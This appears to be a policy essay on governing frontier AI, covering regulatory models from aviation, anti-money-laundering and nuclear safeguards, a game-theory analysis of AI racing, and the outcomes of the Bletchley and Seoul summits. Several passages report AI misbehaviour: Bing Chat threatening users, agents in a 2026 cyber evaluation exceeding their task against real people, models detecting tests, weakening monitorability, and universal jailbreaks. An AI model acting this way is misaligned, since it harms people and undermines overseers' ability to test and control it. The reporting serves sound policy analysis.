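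The improvement was clearest in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, argues that citizens of a stable democracy have less reason to campaign because they already have most of the rights in question, while people in a stable autocracy have strong reasons to campaign but little chance of success. This difference between countries may also partly explain why the 2022 synthesis found no general benefit, since an average over all countries can hide an improvement in some.

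Simmons also ran survey experiments in the United States and Colombia between 2005 and 2011. She asked well-informed respondents whether their government should follow rules against psychological abuse of detainees, even if this made it harder to gather intelligence. She told half of them that a treaty their country had ratified outlawed such abuse. The results suggest that people who know about a treaty expect their government to keep it, though answering a survey takes less effort than campaigning or suing. Simmons cites other research that found more human rights litigation in countries with specific treaty commitments, and better practice where such litigation took place.

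This mechanism suits some AI harms better than others. Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring program can go to court, often under ordinary equality law, and can join others with the same experience, but the future victims of an engineered disease cannot organise in advance. Many of the most advanced developers are also in the United States and China, and Simmons's theory predicts the weakest effects in long-established democracies and secure autocracies. The prediction may not hold for democracies here, because their citizens do not already have strong protection from dangerous AI.

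### Aviation

In the UN Security Council debate of July 2023, Guterres welcomed calls for a UN body on AI and named the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as one possible model. ICAO, a UN agency with 193 member states, sets safety standards for aircraft, crews and airports. Individual countries, rather than ICAO, license airlines. Each does so through its own aviation authority, which needs a statute, trained inspectors and the power to ground an aircraft.

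Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited national aviation authorities rather than the airlines they supervise. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate laws and enough qualified inspectors, and whether the inspectors follow up on the faults they find. ICAO can publicise a serious failing, but it cannot fine a country or close its airspace.

Much of the outside pressure comes from the United States. Since 1992, the Federal Aviation Administration has rated other countries' safety oversight against ICAO's standards. Airlines from countries in the lower of its two rating categories can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones.

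India lost the higher rating in January 2014, largely because it had too few inspectors. It recruited more and regained the rating in April 2015. Mexico, whose airlines depend heavily on American routes, lost its rating in May 2021 and amended its aviation law before regaining it in September 2023. Thailand took more than nine years to regain its rating, from December 2015 to April 2025, and no Thai airline was flying to the United States at the time of the downgrade. Access to the American market may explain the difference in recovery times, though three cases are too few to prove it.

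The ratings show that outside pressure can make a government improve its regulator. Their effect on the number of crashes is harder to establish, because aircraft, navigation and training improved over the same years.

### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, is not based on a treaty. It issues 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to following them. Countries make the recommendations binding by writing them into national law, which makes money laundering a crime and requires banks to verify their customers' identities, keep records and report suspicious payments. The law also allows supervisors to fine banks or withdraw their licences.

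Experts from other countries evaluate how well each country does this. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan, and banks abroad may then treat business with them as riskier. Staff at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a listing reduces the flow of capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its national income. Pakistan was on the list from June 2018 to October 2022 and completed a 34-point programme to get off it.

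This non-binding arrangement has been very good at getting countries to pass laws. In a 2022 review, the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactory rules in place, up from 36% in 2012. But it rated 97% of the assessed countries as only low or moderate at preventing laundering through banks and other private businesses. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system.

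The record of money laundering regulation therefore supports the Institute's emphasis on "robust" national frameworks, but it also shows how little a law can achieve on its own. Governments passed laws under the threat of listing, but in most countries supervisors and banks did not apply them well enough to stop much crime.

### Nuclear material

Guterres's other regulatory model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons let the agency check all their nuclear material. More than 180 have such agreements, and each must run a national system to account for the material. A company that operates a reactor records what it receives, uses and ships. The national authority collects these records and sends them to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare them with measurements, seals and camera recordings. They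 aim to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly the amount needed for one bomb.

National law gives the authority its power over the company, and Security Council resolution 1540 separately requires states to control such material. The inspectors check the authority independently, which is necessary because, in this field, the government that keeps the accounts may itself want a nuclear weapon.

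Iraq's secret weapons programme showed the weakness of relying on a country's own declarations. During the 1980s the IAEA inspected the sites Iraq had declared, while the government pursued the programme elsewhere. Better accounts of declared material would not have revealed the hidden sites. Strong national law was not enough to stop supplies from reaching Iraq either. Chayes and Chayes point out that Iraq obtained them from companies in the United States and West Germany, which should have been among the countries most willing and able to control exports. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, and it is now in force in more than 140 countries.

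### How far these models fit AI

Guterres gave the UN Security Council three reasons why AI would be hard to govern. Powerful models were already widely available to the public. Unlike nuclear material, AI tools could move around the world and leave very little trace. And private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies.

Private companies lead AI development, which makes AI more like aviation or banking than nuclear weapons in this respect. Most airlines and banks are private companies too, and in both fields an international body sets standards while national authorities regulate the firms. The plan by Trager and colleagues to certify countries' AI rules follows the same pattern. An agreement on a technology that is largely in private hands has to rely more on authorities with legal power over companies.

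But an aviation inspector has detailed standards to apply. Jack Clark of Anthropic told the same meeting that there were no standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems for misuse and safety. An ICAO-style auditor visiting a national AI regulator in 2023 would have had little to measure it against.

Wide availability is less of a problem when people use a technology through a company. Anyone can buy an air ticket or open a bank account, but most of the rules apply to the airline or the bank. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can similarly refuse dangerous requests and close a user's account. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, no company controls later use, so the rules have to apply before publication.

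The ease of moving AI weakens the nuclear model most. A careful count can reveal that uranium is missing from a store, but it cannot reveal the theft of a trained model, because a thief who copies the model leaves the original in place. Banking offers a partial alternative. Electronic money also moves in seconds, but the law requires banks to keep records of its movement. Governments could similarly require data centres to record large training runs, which need many physical chips. These records would help regulators detect training more than track copies afterwards. Their effect may also be limited, since authorities seize only a small share of criminal money even with banks' records.

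Outside pressure may be harder to reproduce for AI than any of the technical methods. The American aviation ratings and the FATF's lists work best on countries whose companies need access to foreign markets. The countries that most need strong AI regulators include the United States and China, which have enormous markets of their own and can more easily ignore a bad rating.

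## The argument for international understanding before national regulation

Countries as large as the United States and China can ignore most outside pressure to regulate AI, so other governments may have to convince them that regulation is in their own interest. Sunak's plan for 2023 relied on this kind of persuasion. He wanted governments to agree on the dangers of frontier AI, and Britain to learn how to test for them before writing new laws.

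### Sunak's case

In his speech of 26 October 2023, Sunak gave two reasons for not rushing to regulate AI. He said Britain would always have a presumption in favour of innovation, and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand".

Sunak acknowledged the danger, saying that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build. On the same day, the government published its own analysis of AI's risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Sunak noted that developers had incentives to build the best models as quickly as possible, and said that they should not be the only ones testing those models. To address this, he proposed building expertise inside government.

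Sunak argued that no country could deal with AI alone because it crosses borders. He said that countries had no shared understanding of the risks and could not hope to work together without one. He wanted the summit to agree the first international statement on these risks. He also proposed an expert panel, inspired by the UN's panel on climate science, to keep that understanding up to date. Matt Clifford, his representative for the summit, made the same argument in The House's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, and added that governments had so far lacked the skills and infrastructure to evaluate AI systems.

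These premises support different conclusions. Ignorance about AI is a reason to delay a law, whereas the spread of AI across borders is a reason to negotiate. A government could negotiate and still legislate straight away, as the EU was trying to do.

### What governments already knew

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute replied within hours, in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). Mittelstadt called Sunak's view of current knowledge about AI "overly bleak" and said it ignored years of research into how AI works and the social and ethical risks it creates. A government that waited for full understanding would let companies decide what AI should be like and would then try to limit the damage.

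Mittelstadt also argued that laws can state a society's values before a technology exists. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive had rules on automated decisions long before modern AI, and discrimination law applies to an employer whatever tools it uses. A court can decide that a hiring program has treated women unfairly without knowing how the program ranks people.

This answer works well for harms that the law already recognises, but less well for the dangers at the centre of the summit. A law could say that no model may give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, but officials would still have to decide how much help counts as serious and how to measure it before release. They could not wait and judge the outcome, because lawsuits after the event work poorly for rare disasters.

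Detailed rules can also become outdated. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the European Parliament later added duties for foundation models. A representative of techUK, a trade body, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the draft was not future-proof because it relied on a fixed list of high-risk uses. Executives from 150 businesses complained in June 2023 that the draft would impose disproportionate costs on companies developing foundation models.

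These complaints came from an industry that would have to pay to comply with the rules, but the first is reasonable. Sunak's argument that governments should understand AI before regulating it is strongest against laws that name particular technologies, uses or tests, and weakest against laws that prohibit a familiar harm.

### The ability to test

Jack Clark of Anthropic had made a related argument at the UN Security Council in July. He compared AI development to building engines without understanding the science of combustion. People find uses for a model that its developers never expected, and faults may not appear until after release. Clark concluded that sensible regulation would begin with the ability to evaluate a system for a particular capability or flaw, and that "grand policy ideas" without good measurements would fail.

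If a law requires every frontier model to be "safe" but no test can show whether a model is safe, the regulator has to take the developer's word for it. Clark said that companies already had an information advantage over governments, and warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a form of this called information capture, in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. Governments with their own testers are less vulnerable to this.

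Clark's company would be subject to any such regulation, which is a reason to treat his advice with some caution. But he was asking for more scrutiny of developers, and he said governments could not leave AI development solely to private companies.

Clark's argument also differs from Sunak's on timing. Clark welcomed the emphasis on testing in the EU's draft law and in the rules on generative AI that China had just announced. He described what regulation should contain and did not ask governments to postpone it until the science of testing was mature.

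### Laws that help governments learn

Sunak treated understanding as a precondition for law. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that some laws are a way to gain that understanding. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring packets to list nutritional values is process regulation.

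Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because duties to register models, assess their risks and report incidents produce the missing evidence. If such a duty is badly designed, the likely harm is some unnecessary paperwork.

Their example of what happens otherwise is Bing Chat, a chatbot Microsoft announced in February 2023. It sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft dealt with the problem but never published a report on what caused it, and no law required it to. Companies may even have a reason not to investigate. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against writing down possible dangers, since an opponent could use the documents in court.

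They also list 15 measures that would help governments gather evidence, and check which ones each country had adopted by February 2025. The EU had adopted nine in full and five in part, while the UK had adopted one, its AI institute. The 14 that the UK had not adopted included duties to register frontier models, document basic information about them and label AI-generated content, all similar to safeguards Sunak had suggested in July 2023.

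A defender of Sunak could object that even reporting duties burden small companies and make heavier rules more likely. Casper and colleagues reply that major developers had already promised to meet some of the most demanding requirements on the list. They also say that if new information led to stricter laws, it would be because the information had persuaded people. Neither reply shows that every duty would be worth the burden, but together they make the argument from ignorance a weak objection to a law that mainly requires developers to share what they know.

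### Two states in a race

A simple game shows the stronger basis for the claim that countries must act together. Two states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or race ahead. The numbers below are invented and measure how good each outcome is for the state making the choice.

| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 3 | 0 |
| This state races | 5 | 1 |

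In a simple model, two states each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or race. If the other state restrains its developers, a state gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by restraining its own. If the other state races, the payoffs are 1 for racing and 0 for restraint. Each state is therefore better off racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A state that passes strict rules alone gets 0, the worst result, so a government might want an international agreement first.

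Repeating the choice can change the result, by the same reasoning that Downs and colleagues applied to treaties. Suppose the states face the same choice every year, and each shows restraint until the other races, then races in every later year. A state that cheats gains 2 this year and loses 2 in every later year. If δ is the present value of one unit of benefit received a year later, cheating leaves the state no better off when δ is at least 0.5. Governments that care moderately about the future can therefore sustain restraint without an outside authority.

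But the threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the race is still going next year. If both states think there is an even chance that someone will have gained a permanent lead by then, a δ of 0.95 falls to 0.475 and cheating becomes the better choice. This makes agreements on AI harder to sustain than agreements on trade, where states can always retaliate later.

Verification helps even if the states play only once. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors discover a secret race early enough for the other state to start racing too. A state that cheats can then expect 5 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*, or 5 − 4*p*, which is less than the 3 it gets from restraint when *p* is above one half. Inspectors would depend heavily on records of chips and training runs, which national law would have to require companies to keep, as it does for nuclear material. Neither repetition nor verification helps a state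 that expects the other to race openly, so the two states still need a way to begin restraint at the same time.

### The button on Mars

Michael Cohen, an Oxford researcher, thought a better understanding of AI could remove the dilemma. In January 2023 a member of a House of Commons committee asked him whether regulation could realistically prevent an AI system from seizing control, given that this would take global rules that nobody would have to obey. Cohen replied that the game theory was not complicated if people shared an understanding of the risks. He asked the members to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would kill everyone if someone pressed it. If every country knew this, he argued, none would race to reach it.

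In Cohen's example, the game has different payoffs. Nobody has to enforce an agreement to leave the button alone, because pressing it is bad for whoever does it.

Most real beliefs about AI are less certain than this. Suppose each country that races lowers both countries' payoffs by a fixed amount, because it adds some risk of a disaster that would hit both. The next table shows the game with different values for that amount.

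| Loss that each racing state causes to both | Both restrain | Lone racer | Lone restrainer | Both race | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Both race |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 | −1.5 | −2 | Each prefers to race only if the other restrains |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −3 | −5 | Both restrain |

With a loss of 3, restraint is the better choice whatever the other state does, and Cohen is right that the problem disappears. With a loss of 1.5, both states agree that the danger is real and that both racing would be the worst result, but each hopes the other will hold back. They would still need inspections or some other reason to trust each other. An international statement that AI carries serious risks might therefore change much less than Cohen's example implies.

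The table also shows why governments need a shared understanding. If one government believes the loss is 3 and the other believes it is 0, the first restrains and the second races. Persuading the second government would then help the first more than almost anything it could do at home, which is the best argument for Sunak's priorities.

However, it does not support delaying national rules. A government that believes in the larger danger does better by restraining its own developers at once, scoring −3 rather than −5 if the other state races. Only a government that doubts the danger or thinks it is moderate has a reason to wait for others.

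Osborne, a professor of machine learning who gave evidence alongside Cohen, also saw some hope in a shared view of the danger, because countries had controlled the use of nuclear weapons for decades. But Osborne thought a "massive" AI arms race was already under way, both between the United States and China and among technology companies. Google, for example, had publicly said it would reconsider how much risk to accept in releasing AI tools because of competition from OpenAI.

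That example shows that the game is simplified, because it treats each state as a single player who can choose restraint. A government that has accepted the danger still has to restrain its companies, which are racing each other. Many of the biggest developers continued to compete even though, as Sunak observed, they were themselves warning of serious risks. If leaders understand the danger, their governments may reach an agreement, but they need some power over developers to keep it.

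### Companies that move

Governments have reason to fear regulating first because companies can move to countries with looser rules. A strict country might lose jobs and investment while its citizens continue to use the same models over the internet.

The risk that a national law will push AI developers to move their training abroad depends on what the law covers. For example, a developer might earn €400 million a year from customers in a country where a new safety rule would cost it €50 million a year. If the rule covers only models trained in that country, the developer can train its models elsewhere, avoid the cost and keep its customers. If the rule covers every model sold there, the developer can avoid the cost only by leaving the market, which would mean giving up €400 million a year in revenue to save €50 million.

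A country with a small market has less power over developers. If the developer earned only €30 million a year there, it would do better to leave than to comply, and local businesses would lose access to its models. Rules on training have a further limit in a country like Britain, because an American developer can train a model in the United States without any presence in Britain.

Companies do not always look for the weakest rules, though. Matthias Holweg, also of Oxford, told Oxford Sparks that firms would rather meet one global standard than several competing ones. Holweg expected that standard to be the EU's AI Act and thought British rules would be irrelevant to most companies. If that is right, a government with a large market can legislate first and spread its rules abroad without a treaty, while one with a medium-sized market gains more from joining others.

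Regulatory arbitrage can undermine an international agreement as well as a national law. If 30 countries sign an agreement and one of them does not enforce it, a company can move to that country and still claim to operate in a member state. This is a reason to have common rules on what developers may sell, but it also supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that each country must be able to enforce those rules.

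### Safeguards without legislation

Sunak thought Britain would have some protection while it waited. On 4 July 2023 he appeared before the Liaison Committee, whose members chair the other Commons committees. He listed several possible safeguards, including watermarks on AI-generated material, the reporting and licensing of large training runs, and openness about training data. He thought the government could "probably do lots of this without legislation" (House of Commons Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2023).

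Greg Clark, the chair of the science committee, pointed out that the leading developers were calling for legislation. Sunak replied that the developers wanted governments to set safeguards and were being very cooperative. He suggested that the first stages might require only access to the models and people to evaluate them.

This seems plausible for access but not for licensing, because a licence means little unless the state can stop companies without one. Eight days later, the government was asked in a parliamentary question what it was doing to introduce the reporting and licensing of training runs. Replying for the department in *Artificial Intelligence*, Scully (2023) pointed to the white paper's principles and to the assurance techniques and technical standards that supported them.

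The new institute gave Sunak's position its best support. Now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers have used the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK Government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

In one set of tests, AISI measured how long its specialists needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold improvement. The specialists could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

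These results show that a government can learn a great deal and help make models safer without a law on frontier AI. They do not show how much of the improvement the institute caused, since developers had their own reasons to fix such faults. The variation between companies is also to be expected when each decides for itself how much to do. The institute's lack of legal powers matters most when a developer does not want to cooperate.

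### What testing had shown by the end of 2026

The argument for understanding AI before regulating it depends on knowledge catching up with the technology, or at least coming close enough for lawmakers to act on it. Three years of testing give reasons to doubt that this will happen.

By 2026 developers were increasingly releasing AI systems as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help. A common way to control an agent is to have another AI model monitor it. The monitor reads the agent's actions, and often the reasoning it writes out as it works, and tries to stop anything harmful. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 paper by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how such oversight might become more difficult.

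The institute then looked for these changes in new models before their release. It published the results on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) and in a technical report. Several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

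AISI acknowledges that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. More testing may not make such a guarantee possible. Cohen warned the Commons committee in 2023 that testing a system would not help much in ruling out something truly catastrophic. Cohen wanted laws to target dangerous designs instead, particularly agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world.

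Testing has also caused harm. During a cyber evaluation that AISI reported in August 2026, AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran.

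Some of the evidence supports Sunak. A law written in 2023 around tests for chatbots would have needed revision by 2026, and without the institute the British government would know much less about the decline in monitoring. Clark's emphasis on evaluation also looks justified. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) was still calling for better tools to measure AI safety three years after Clark told the UN Security Council that no testing standards existed.

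But the same findings weaken the case for waiting to regulate until the tools are ready. Some of what governments can learn about a model depends on how its developer builds it, such as whether the model writes out its reasoning in a form people can read. If developers move away from such designs, more research by the institute may not recover that information. Understanding AI could then depend on a rule requiring developers to keep their models open to monitoring.

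### The cost of waiting

Delaying regulation is sensible when it yields useful knowledge and allows little harm in the meantime. Suppose a law passed today has an even chance of containing a flaw that would cost £100 million. If a year of research would reveal the flaw, waiting saves £50 million on average, so it is worthwhile as long as the law would have prevented less than £50 million of harm in that year. If models change so quickly that next year's law would be just as likely to contain a flaw, waiting allows a year of preventable harm without improving the law.

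Sunak said that AI was developing at "breath taking speed". He offered this as a reason to keep updating the world's shared understanding, but it also makes each year without rules riskier. The parliamentary timetable could prolong the delay, since the Commons committee had warned that missing the next session would probably mean no new law until late 2025.

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to postpone regulation for years. The comparison fits Sunak poorly, because those industries wanted doubt to continue, while his government paid for research to reduce it. A better comparison from the same paper is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. The earlier successes had made engineers less attentive to warnings. Likewise,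 the lack of AI disasters so far may be weak evidence about the risk of the rare accidents that were the summit's main concern.

Cohen, by contrast, told the Commons committee that because nobody knew when AI systems would exceed human abilities, governments should prepare for it to happen early. If it took longer, they would have prepared too soon, but if it happened quickly and they had done nothing, it would be too late to start.

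## What the Bletchley summit agreed and which promises were kept

On 1 November 2023, the summit's first day, 28 countries and the European Union joined the Bletchley Declaration, the international statement on AI's risks that Sunak had wanted. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil and Nigeria. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

### The text of the Declaration

The governments agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misused it or lost control of it. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe.

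The governments set themselves a two-part agenda. The first part was to identify the risks that concerned them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them. The second was to build "respective risk-based policies across our countries". Each government would write its own policies and work with the others "as appropriate", and all accepted that these policies might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Under this second heading they listed greater openness from developers, tools for testing models, and more expertise and research in the public sector, but not legislation, licences, liability or penalties.

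"Policy" is also a broader term than regulation. Britain's voluntary white paper principles and the EU's draft AI Act were both consistent with the Declaration, and a country that did nothing could say that its circumstances did not require action. On regulation, the governments recognised only that countries "should consider" the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, which echoed the title of the British white paper. The Declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times.

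The Declaration put no legal duty on anyone. The governments set no deadlines for their policies, created no body to check on progress and agreed no penalty for inaction. They asked even less of companies, which they encouraged to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The only promises that anyone could easily check later were to support an international research network on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

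The Declaration gave governments nothing specific to put into law, so it is a weak test of the Ada Lovelace Institute's claim. It is a better test of Sunak's hope that a shared understanding of the risks would help countries act together.

### The roundtables

About 150 people attended the summit, and on the first day they split into eight discussions. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the chairs' summaries, which Britain published as host and not as a statement of its own policy. No country signed them, but they are useful evidence of what ministers, executives and researchers thought when they did not have to agree on a text.

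Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible for the white paper, chaired the discussion on what developers should do. Her group thought companies were making significant progress on their safety policies but needed to improve them within "months, not years". It also concluded these policies were only a baseline and "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate". This was close to what the Institute had said about voluntary commitments, but it did not contradict Sunak, because the group gave no date by which governments should regulate.

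Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, chaired the discussion on national policymakers. Participants thought that regulation was compatible with innovation and could encourage it, both through product safety laws and through "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. This view challenged one of the white paper's main reasons for keeping its principles out of statute. The group also wanted governments to share resources and build their expertise.

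The discussion on the international community, led by Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, produced three priorities for countries over the next 12 months: develop a shared understanding of frontier AI, coordinate their safety research and testing, and make sure that people everywhere benefit from the technology. The priorities did not include common rules for developers. Across the three summaries, the role of international meetings was to produce knowledge, while rules were left to national governments. The Institute held roughly the same view.

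Some participants wanted to go further. A group led by Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, discussed restricting some kinds of frontier development, or even pausing it. The group noted that such measures would work only if governments could stop "bad actors" from getting around them. Scientists in another group thought companies selling AI should have to prove it is safe.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists the more ambitious ideas from both days. Several participants said that voluntary commitments would need "a legal or regulatory footing in due course". Others suggested that governments should test models early in training, or treat a model as dangerous until its developer had shown otherwise. The participants put off all these ideas until the next summits, in South Korea and France.

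### The statement on safety testing

A smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies met on the second day. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French developer Mistral AI. China, which had joined the Declaration a day earlier, was not in the group. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records what the group agreed about testing the next generation of models for dangers to national security, safety and society.

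The governments accepted an increasing role in making sure that outsiders tested frontier models before and after release. Each would be responsible for the models developed in its own country, under its own law. Most of the work therefore fell to the United States, since eight of the ten companies were American and a ninth, Google DeepMind, had an American parent. A country that only used the models would depend on tests done elsewhere, though it kept the right to protect its own citizens.

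The wording was cautious. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing, and "will plan to" work towards shared methods and, in due course, shared standards. Britain was more specific, saying its new AI Safety Institute would be ready in time to assess the models due in 2024.

According to the chair's summary, companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, but the joint statement contains no promise by any company to hand over a model. That left room for disagreement about what each developer had accepted. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four main developers had not yet given the British institute the pre-release access they had agreed to, though the institute later studied many frontier systems.

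### The report on the science of AI

Sunak's proposal for an international expert panel produced the clearest result. All the countries at Bletchley welcomed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, and the British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. An interim version appeared at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025.

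The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. It drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with members from over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the EU. The United States is not on the published list of countries that nominated panel members. It commented on drafts but declined to back the final report, even though most of the leading AI developers are American.

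The writers had full control of the content and made no policy recommendations. They described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. They also reported that testing before release had become harder because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Both findings cast some doubt on Sunak's hope that governments would understand AI first and then write sensible laws.

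Governments kept this promise without any national AI law. This is consistent with the Institute's claim, because the report did not require any company to change. It is much harder to tell whether the report has changed what governments do. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* quotes Bengio as expecting no treaties to emerge from the New Delhi summit, although he thought informal coordination also had value.

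A second panel, with 40 members, now does similar work at the United Nations. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel presented its first report in July 2026 in Geneva, where, according to Brookings, the United States took part only at working level. The panel's members warned that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on it.

### The network of institutes

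In the Declaration, governments had promised to support an international research network. At Seoul, the EU and the ten countries that had joined the testing statement took this further in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco that November to start work. The nine were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

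In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations. They can compare methods and publish advice, but the network gives them no authority over developers. According to NIST, the American standards agency, the network began with more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as fake images, and with the results of a first joint testing exercise.

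In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus on the science of testing, with Britain as coordinator. The United States remained a member, which suggests that technical cooperation can survive a change of government better than joint statements about risk.

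The network did not complete its first guidance on good practice until 2026, the third year after Bletchley. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance advises independent testers on how to choose what to measure, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. Developers do not have to follow the guidance, but it partly fills the gap in testing standards that Jack Clark had described to the Security Council. The network was still preparing further advice on AI agents.

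### What companies promised at Seoul

The Seoul summit produced the most specific promises of the summit series. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. The text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it planned to stay below them. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Before the French summit in February 2025, the company also had to publish a safety framework describing these arrangements.

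Keeping these promises would require companies to give up valuable products when the danger was too great. But each company chose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and could change its approach later if it publicly explained why. There was no penalty for breaking any of the commitments, so they are a good test of the Institute's doubts about voluntary commitments.

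Several groups have checked what the companies did. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog organisation, graded the original 16 signatories just after the deadline. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, summarises the results. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research group that tests AI models, covers all 20 signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the contents of the frameworks that existed.

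| Study | Companies | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | 16 original signatories | Had the company met every part of the promise to publish? | 6 had, 4 had in part, 6 fell short |
| METR, late 2025 | All 20 signatories | Had the company published a safety framework? | 12 had, 2 had published something narrower, 6 had not |
| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | The 12 with frameworks | How well did the framework meet 65 criteria for managing risk? | Scores from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18% |

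METR's count places IBM and Samsung between the companies that kept their promise and those that broke it. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures, and so reports that eight of the 20 companies broke their promise. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, but also Mistral AI and the American company Inflection AI.

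Twelve of the 20 companies published frameworks, which is a fair result for a promise without a penalty. But the count overstates the summit's effect, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted such frameworks before Seoul, and the commitments partly copied them. At most nine companies published one because of the summit, and some of those might have done so anyway.

Publishing was also the easiest part. Stelling and colleagues, who worked for the research group SaferAI, took their criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They assessed how each company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked that the scoring was consistent across companies. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

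Anthropic received the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. If the eight companies without a full framework counted as zero, the median for all 20 signatories would fall from 18% to 10.5%. A company that copied the industry's best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject cannot fully explain the low scores.

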